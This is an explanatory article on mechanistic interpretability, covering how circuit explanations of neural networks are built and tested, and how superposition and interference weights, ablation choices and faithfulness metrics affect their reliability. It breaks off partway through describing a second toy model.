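# Reliability of circuit-level explanations of neural networks when features interfere

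## What is a circuit explanation, and what is interference between features?

A circuit explanation accounts for a neural network's behaviour by pointing to a small set of the network's parts and the connections between them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one part affects another, without any explanation of what they do. A researcher who offers a circuit explanation claims that, out of millions or billions of weights, a few connections carry out the behaviour, and that a person can follow the steps.

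Neural networks seem to store many more features of their input than they can keep separate. The features therefore share parts of the network and interfere with one another, and a researcher can draw a simple circuit that differs from what the network computes.

### Circuits in image classifiers

The circuits programme started with vision, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) proposed tracing individual neurons and weights through InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A neuron in such a network adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

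A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The activations of a layer of 500 neurons are 500 numbers, which together give a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that someone claims carries out a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues took the parts to be features and the connections to be the weights between them.

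One of the clearest cases from Olah and colleagues is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. These neurons receive input from simpler curve detectors earlier in the network. The weights from an early detector to a later one with the same orientation form a small grid, and the positive weights in that grid lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron becomes active when short stretches of curve line up. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights by hand according to this account and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This is a harder test than finding a pattern in the weights. They admitted that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

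Other neurons in InceptionV1 have no single label. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a quality that cats and cars share. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is called polysemantic. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read, because if a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between features.

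A network can mix unrelated features in the same neurons even after it has learned to separate them. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One fairly late layer has a clean car detector, built from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, because later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was there as long as the two rarely appear together.

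### The parts of a transformer

Most language models use a different design, the transformer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how to look for circuits in transformers.

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to the vector at each position, and the running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. All the layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no computation of its own.

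The layers are either MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process information within one position, or attention layers, which move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An attention layer consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head scores how well the current position matches each position it can draw on, turns the scores into proportions, and adds a mixture of information from those positions to the current one in those proportions. One set of weights determines where a head takes information from and another determines what it does with that information, so researchers can study the two separately. An MLP layer is a bank of neurons much like those in InceptionV1. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a ReLU or a similar but smoother function, and adds a fixed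 vector, scaled by its activation, back into the stream. Finally, the model converts the last vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

Each part adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can calculate the direct linear effect of any part on any later one, even across many layers, by multiplying the matrices between them. The product is called a virtual weight. The shortest such path runs from a token's embedding straight to the logits, and according to Elhage and colleagues it often helps predict pairs like "Barack" followed by "Obama".

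Researchers differ on what the parts of a transformer circuit should be. Some use whole attention heads and MLP layers. For example, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, define circuit discovery as identifying the subset of a model's components responsible for a task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prefer features, arguing that large components play many unrelated roles across the text a model handles.

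The residual stream is also crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers of neurons have already written to the stream, or 100 neurons for every dimension, and as many again will read from it later. The 2021 paper largely avoids this problem by covering only models with at most two layers, which have attention heads and no MLP neurons. In a note added in February 2023, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. Olah and his coauthors had suspected that superposition was the cause.

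### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles.

Three features can share two dimensions if each has a unit vector 120 degrees from the other two: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). The stored vector is the sum of these three vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The reading for a feature is the dot product of that sum with the feature's own vector. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5, so each reading equals the feature's own strength minus half the total strength of the other two.

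| Strengths stored | Readings | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the first feature is active, the second reads −0.5 instead of 0. The ReLU sets that to zero, and the network recovers all three features exactly. When the first two are both active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5, an effect called interference. Interference can also erase features entirely. A second feature at half strength reads zero when the first is at full strength, and all three read zero when all are at full strength. A later neuron that receives 0.5 for the first feature also cannot distinguish, from that number alone, a weak feature active by itself from a strong one active alongside another.

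Whether the triangle is better than dropping a feature depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently and always at strength 1, and measure the damage by the squared error of the readings. Placing two features at right angles and replacing the third with the best constant guess gives an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle gives no error when at most one feature is active, an error of 0.5 when two are active (probability 3p²(1 − p)), and an error of 3 when all three are active (probability p³). Its average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015, roughly 65 times smaller than the 0.0099 from dropping a feature. The two errors are equal when p = 1/3, and above that, dropping a feature gives the smaller error.

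Most properties of text are far rarer than one in three. For example, few tokens refer to any particular famous person or appear in a clause about music. The trade-off also improves with more dimensions, because a space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary training finds such arrangements. Its model is trained to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the end. In a test with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features stored depended on how often they were zero. When features were usually active, the model stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of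 the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the paper gives the equilateral triangle as the best strategy.

The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the unwanted −0.5 in the top row of the table would count as an error every time any feature was active, and Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. Small positive interference can also cause almost no error, because the model can learn a negative bias, a constant subtracted before the ReLU, that pushes it below zero. The arrangement of features in the trained models also depended on which ones occurred together. Features that always appeared together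 tended to be at right angles, where they don't interfere with each other, and features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to large language models, because the features were synthetic and Elhage and colleagues thought the neat polygons might partly be a quirk of the toy model. There is also no satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify, or any property that humans understand, which is too narrow because a network might discover something new. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The definition matters because the claim that a real network has more features than dimensions depends on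 how one counts features. Still, the cat-and-car neuron and the crowded residual stream are what one would expect if real networks behave like the toy model.

### Sharing a part, and a connection with no job

People often use "superposition" or "interference" loosely for two problems that are worth keeping apart.

In one form of interference, features share a neuron that is useful for each of them. For example, a neuron may respond to both cat faces and car fronts. A researcher who studies it only on pictures of cats will call it a cat detector. That explanation is correct for the pictures studied but incomplete, so it fails on pictures of cars even though the network is working as it should. Sharing also complicates experiments, because switching the neuron off to test its effect on cats also removes part of what the network uses to process cars.

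The other problem is the interference weight, a connection that has no useful function and exists only because features share dimensions. The −0.5 between the first and second features in the triangle is an example, since storing three numbers and reading them back does not require one feature to inhibit another. Interference weights cause the opposite error, because someone who reads the circuit off the weights will include a step that is not part of the algorithm. A weight's value alone does not show whether the connection is useful. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. These pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between the two. This inhibition is part of the algorithm, but in a table of weights it would look just like interference.

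In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found an accidental connection in a trained one-layer transformer. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but other paths through the model normally outweigh it.

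The two problems also call for different remedies. To address sharing, researchers use added networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of features that are closer to monosemantic. But as Turner and colleagues point out, even a perfect list of features would leave interference weights in place, because the model still has to write those features into the narrow residual stream and read them out.

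### Explaining one prompt, or all of them

The damage interference does to a circuit explanation depends on how many inputs the explanation is meant to cover. A local explanation describes the computation on one prompt, while a global explanation is meant to hold on all inputs. The curve-detector account is global because the weights it describes are the same for every photograph.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly give local circuit explanations. In one example, they gave a small language model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with DAG. Their explanation is an attribution graph, which shows the features active on that prompt and how they affect one another and the output. Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the first letters of those words,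 and these feed a feature that promotes the token DAG.

The strength of each arrow in an attribution graph is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the virtual weight. If a feature is inactive, every arrow from it has zero strength, however large the weights. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so this removes many interference weights without anyone having to identify them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs.

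In exchange, their scope is narrower. The DAG graph gives no guarantee about the next acronym, where other features will be active and other weights will matter. The method also holds attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, so the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. Predicting what a model will do on untried text requires something closer to a global account, which means distinguishing the useful connections from the accidental ones. In a note they describe as very preliminary, Olah and colleagues suggest that this may be the fundamental bottleneck.

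## How is a circuit tested, and what does a high score show?

Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the output stays the same. A high score means the chosen parts can produce the behaviour under the test's conditions. It is much harder to show that the intact network produces the behaviour in the same way.

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who analysed GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

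### A circuit for choosing between two names

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

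A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, along with its earlier position. Induction heads produce the same signal less directly, using information that previous token heads have copied to the word after the first "John". At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read the signal and reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

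The last two classes of heads fit the procedure less well. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads take over when the ordinary name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference changed a lot, they counted the head as important and then looked for the heads that influenced it. They also checked the labels given to individual heads. In over 95% of cases, if a name mover head attended fully to a name, that name would be among the five tokens the head promoted most,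 compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Three ways to remove information

To test the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues had to run them without the model's other heads. Later parts of the network still need input from the missing heads, so researchers replace each missing activation with a value that should not carry the relevant information. This is called ablation, and the choice of value affects the test result.

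Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on a head's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of inputs. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three different names. This kept the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removed the information about which name occurred twice. Resampling ablation uses the activation from one other input, called the donor.

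Suppose a head outputs 11 when the first name is the repeated one and 9 when the second is. Zero ablation shifts its output by about 10, although only the difference of 2 between the two outputs carries information. Mean ablation gives 10, a value the head never produces. Resampling gives 9 or 11, which are both normal outputs, but the value taken from another prompt is sometimes the correct one by chance.

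Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling. Someone who leaves a part out of a circuit usually means that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that nothing uses them. Resampling keeps the activations in their usual range and breaks only their link to the current input.

When features interfere, ablating those outside a circuit can change the output even if the circuit includes exactly the right feature. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, the first feature's reading is 0.5 when the first two are both at full strength. If a circuit includes only the first feature, zero ablation of the second raises the reading to 1, which doubles the next neuron's input. If the second feature is active on 1% of inputs, mean ablation gives a reading of 0.995, while resampling gives 1 on most draws and 0.5 on the rest.

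### Turning outputs into a score

Output faithfulness is how closely the network's outputs stay the same when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. For IOI, the usual score is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

score = 100% × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

The circuit's average logit difference was about 3.10, so Wang and colleagues reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. This formula assumes that a circuit with no relevant information would score zero, which is roughly true for IOI but not for every task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore use a normalised version:

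normalised score = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

In these formulas, m is the circuit's result, b is the full model's result on the original prompt, and b′ is the full model's result on a corrupted prompt, which is changed to call for a different answer. To test grammatical agreement, for example, researchers change "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet", which makes "is" more likely than "are". If b is 0.4, b′ is −0.4 and m is 0.2, the circuit recovers 50% by the first formula and 75% by the second.

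Both formulas ignore every token outside the chosen answers. KL divergence compares the whole probability distributions:

KL = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y, where p is the full model's distribution and q is the circuit's. A value of zero means that the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, "John" 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89 has the same logit difference as the model, and so a perfect score on that measure, even though it is much less likely to produce either name. If the circuit spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens in the same proportions as the model does, the KL divergence is about 0.58.

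### Sufficient, complete and minimal circuits

The 87% score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer in place. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on a large part of the network that the diagram omits. The score also covers only sentences from the templates, and the circuit would have to be tested separately on other prompts.

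A sufficient circuit can also miss parts that the network uses. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either works. One circuit alone gets a perfect score, but an explanation that includes only that circuit is incomplete. In a simple test of necessity, researchers ablate the circuit and look for a loss of performance. They would find none here because the other circuit still works, so the ablated circuit would seem to do nothing.

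Wang and colleagues addressed this with a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit is complete, the two should remain similar for every K. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that added heads to K one at a time to find the worst case produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. That gap is 87% of the model's original logit difference, which coincidentally matches the circuit's score. Removing the same heads can therefore eliminate most of the circuit's performance while leaving most of the full model's intact, or the reverse.

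A high faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit of 26 heads. The smaller circuit therefore scores better on output faithfulness, but removing random sets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found other heads to remove first, so that also removing that head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a head can pass even if it matters only after others are removed, as backup heads do.

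### Testing the mechanism

A circuit is mechanistically faithful if it computes the output in the same way as the intact network. A perfect output score cannot show this. For example, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports circuits with a faithfulness of 1 on IOI and two other tasks. Those circuits reproduce the measured behaviour, but their scores would be the same even if the descriptions of what each head does were wrong.

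One useful test of a circuit explanation is to use it to predict when the model will fail. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but weaker evidence for the details of the explanation, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

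Causal scrubbing tests the steps more directly. A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a graph and matches each step to a part of the network. For example, a small model might receive three numbers and report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the answers, while part C and the third number are irrelevant.

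Under this hypothesis, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent for A because the first number exceeds 3 in both, so the researcher can replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output to the input, making as many replacements as the hypothesis permits. It repeats this on many inputs, and the researcher compares the average performance with the intact model's.

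Ordinary ablation would replace only C. If A actually passed on the size of the first number and D used it, ordinary ablation could miss the mistake, but swapping the activation for 5 with the activation for 8 might expose it.

Redwood Research admits that causal scrubbing cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. It tests which inputs a part treats as equivalent, so it cannot distinguish a part that represents "greater than 3" from one that represents "not greater than 3". A very broad hypothesis also passes easily because it permits few replacements. The method also takes a lot of computation because it treats every path through the network separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

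Causal abstraction also compares a network with a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A typical experiment includes swaps that should change the answer. For example, the right answer for the input (0, 0, 7) is no. If A's activation is replaced with its value on (8, 0, 7), the algorithm gives yes, and the network should too. Many successful predictions of this kind are better evidence than a preserved output, although a swap can sometimes work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

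Researchers still have to propose the algorithm and decide which parts of the network match its steps. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that they may miss a real causal structure if they test the wrong matches.

### Keeping a part or keeping a connection

Most circuit diagrams show parts joined by arrows, but many tests do not test the arrows. In a node evaluation, researchers keep the chosen parts along with every connection that leaves them. In an edge evaluation, they keep only the connections in the diagram. A retained head then sends its current output along those connections, and all other later parts receive a replacement value in its place. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a part v as

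input to v = Σ [i · z + (1 − i) · z′]

where the sum runs over the earlier parts connected to v. For each one, i is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if not, z is the earlier part's output on the current run, and z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The value z can differ from the one in the intact network, because the earlier part may itself have received replacements.

The choice between the two evaluations can greatly change the size of a circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted circuits from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known computations. One circuit's diagram has 30 connections, but reproducing its node evaluation required keeping all the outgoing connections of its parts, 587 in total. A high score in the node evaluation is evidence about those 587 connections and does not show whether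 the 30 in the diagram would be enough.

A node evaluation keeps any interference weights going out from the chosen parts, so a diagram could omit these weights and still get a high score, even if they affect the output.

### What changes when the test changes

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular words but tested it with node evaluation. Miller and colleagues retested it in the way closest to the original claim, using edge evaluation at the same words with mean ablation. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name by a larger margin than the full model did. Scores were generally lower when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, or when they ablated the heads at every word rather than only at the words outside the circuit's description.

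The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI results, where some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% score is an average over both good and bad matches on individual prompts.

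Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one, because each defines a different task. Their example is a tiny transformer built to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Part of its computation uses the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the connection that carries it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection becomes essential. Both results are correct for this network. Similarly, an IOI circuit tested with mean ablation is given the information that the next word is a name, while one tested with zero ablation has to work that out. Because results depend on the ablation method, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues built the software in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) to report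 several checks instead of a single score.

Comparing a new circuit with a published one does not avoid the problem, because overlap counts all parts equally, even though losing one part can ruin a circuit. Hanna and colleagues examined edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. EAP's circuits shared many parts with circuits found by hand but often had poor output faithfulness. For grammatical agreement, they failed completely until they had about 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed a crucial connection from the input to the first MLP. Hanna and colleagues also compared a circuit for naming a capital city's country with one for naming an object's category. The two circuits shared 58% of their combined parts, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, while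 the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining network's performance has no statistical relation to the full model's.
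- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits that programmers had written into small models passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

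These tests are so strict that a circuit that performs 1% worse than the model on every prompt fails equivalence, because it never outperforms the model. Shi and colleagues therefore also tested whether each circuit was more faithful than a chosen proportion of random circuits. They concluded that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks, even if they fall short of the ideal. That conclusion seems reasonable for the IOI circuit too, which contains many of the right parts but leaves some out and probably includes connections it doesn't need.

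### When the score favours the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and many automated methods search for the circuit with the highest score. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested this use by comparing circuits of equal size, so that no circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the network.

Geng and colleagues calculated two numbers for each circuit in a pair. F is the faithfulness score, which in most experiments is the negative KL divergence on 100 prompts. Q measures behaviour on 100 other prompts, as the percentage on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even if that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the percentage of completions with a valid later year. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q.

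The edited circuits are published circuits in which some parts were swapped for others without a search method. The table gives the percentage of pairs of these circuits that were misranked. The acronym task is to predict the letters of a three-letter acronym.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
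| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Under zero ablation, choosing the higher-scoring of two Greater-Than circuits worked slightly worse than choosing at random. When the higher-scoring circuit was the worse one, the average loss was 25.5 percentage points in Q. Under resampling, the median loss across the four tasks was 1 point, although the loss was at least 5 points for 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs.

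The problem was more common among circuits found by automated methods. Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times on each task. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep, and 15.9% from EAP. The rate was 20.6% for ACDC, which removes connections one by one, and 24.4% for EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients between the corrupted and original prompts. The average losses were between 0.9 and 2 points, so some of these pairs were close to a tie. KL divergence and answer agreement can reasonably rank such pairs differently.

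Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to what they call context distortion. A circuit's parts normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Ablation replaces those signals, so the parts operate under conditions that may never arise in the intact network. One circuit can score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less. The triangle example is a simple case, since removing one feature changes the reading of another that shares its dimensions.

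To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the automated methods, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points and the same wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, without changing the circuits. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked.

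The researchers corrected 92 pairs at the highest level, where they restored 80% of the eligible groups of connections. These successes are less surprising, because restoring most of the missing signals makes both circuits resemble the intact model. The 60 cases where restoring about 5% was enough, typically the excluded connections into a single part, are stronger evidence. Even then, the restored signals might have supplied information that belongs to the task, which would mean that the circuit was missing a part and that a distorted context was not the only problem.

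The larger limitation is that Q itself comes from runs with resampling. Geng and colleagues call a circuit better when it behaves more like the model while receiving signals from other prompts. This gives resampling an advantage in the table, because scores from the other two ablations have to predict the results of a different kind of test. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling identify different circuits as good. To conclude that zero ablation is wrong, one must already accept resampling as the standard.

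In the resampling results, F and Q use the same kind of ablation, so the 13.2% to 24.4% cannot come from such a disagreement. But if resampling distorts the context, it can also distort Q, and the circuit with the higher Q may simply tolerate foreign signals better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without changing the conditions in which it works.

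## Why do features that share dimensions produce connections that do no useful work?

When features share dimensions, training cannot set the strength of each connection between them separately. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others, including some that do no useful work. These connections make circuits harder to isolate.

Suppose one layer writes 10,000 features into a 500-dimensional space and a later layer reads 10,000 features from it. There are 100 million possible connections between the two sets of features, but the matrices that write and read them contain only 10 million numbers, so most connections have to take whatever values follow from the others. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

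### From three vectors to nine connections

The triangle of three features in two dimensions is small enough to write out every connection. It is a case of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues, where x is the list of features and h is its compressed form:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature vectors, and b is the bias, which is zero in the triangle. Substituting the first line into the second gives

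x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b) = ReLU(Ux + b), where U = WᵀW

The matrix U contains the virtual weights. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of feature vectors i and j, which is the direct effect of input feature j on output i.

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

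Olah and colleagues point out that the model is also a very simple circuit that copies each feature to its own output. With three dimensions, U could be the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. With only two dimensions, the six off-diagonal weights are −0.5 instead of 0.

We can see what one of these weights does by setting the weight from feature 1 to output 2 to zero. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, output 2 receives 0 instead of −0.5, and the ReLU returns 0 in either case. If features 1 and 2 are both active, output 2 rises from 0.5 to the correct value of 1, and the total squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If all three are active, the error falls from 3 to 2.25. When each feature is active on 1% of inputs, removing this weight lowers the average error by about 0.000026. Removing the diagonal weight that copies feature 1 raises it by about 0.01,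 an effect almost 400 times as large.

Training could not have made this improvement, because no choice of W gives the edited matrix. The edit is possible only in what Olah and colleagues call the lifted model, an imaginary larger network in which every connection has its own weight.

### Two definitions that can disagree

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. The first compares U with the ideal weights, which are the ones that would work best if training could set every connection separately. Interference is the difference:

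interference = observed weight − ideal weight

The second definition depends on what the weight contributes to the network. A researcher sets one virtual weight to zero and measures the change in the loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with the weight

If ΔL is clearly positive, the weight is real. If it is zero or negative, the weight is interference.

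The two definitions give the same result for the triangle but different results when superposition distorts a useful connection. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.6. The first definition counts the difference of −0.4 as interference. Under the second, the whole observed weight is real, because removing the connection does harm. The lifted model might also have a useful connection of 0.3 where the small network has none. The missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition but not under the second, because there is no connection to remove.

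Two accidental weights can also cancel. Suppose features A and B are always active together and both connect to an output that should stay at zero, A with a weight of 0.3 and B with −0.3. Both ideal weights are zero, so both weights are interference under the first definition. But removing only B's weight leaves an unwanted 0.3 at the output, so B's weight is real under the second definition.

To find the ideal weights, Olah and colleagues suggest learning which of the existing virtual weights to keep, with a small penalty for each one kept. Another option is to train the lifted model further and watch which connections disappear, but they warn that the extra capacity could lead training to change the features or add connections that the small network never had. Features are also rarely perfectly monosemantic, so an accidental weight may help very slightly.

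Both definitions require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model. In 2025, Olah and colleagues were training added networks with tens of millions of features, and even ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. The first definition requires training that many weights, and the second requires testing each one separately.

### Why ignoring small weights fails

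Ignoring small weights would take much less work. This works in the triangle, where every real weight is 1 and every interference weight is −0.5. Olah and colleagues also trained a version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. When they trained it twice from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two models.

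A similar pattern had appeared in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a one-layer language model and then calculated the features' virtual weights to the logits. The resemblance suggested that real models have interference weights too. But useful and accidental weights were harder to separate in the language model. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, the two kinds overlapped in size.

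To reproduce that overlap, Olah and colleagues built a second toy model, which has to compute something more complicated than a copy:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

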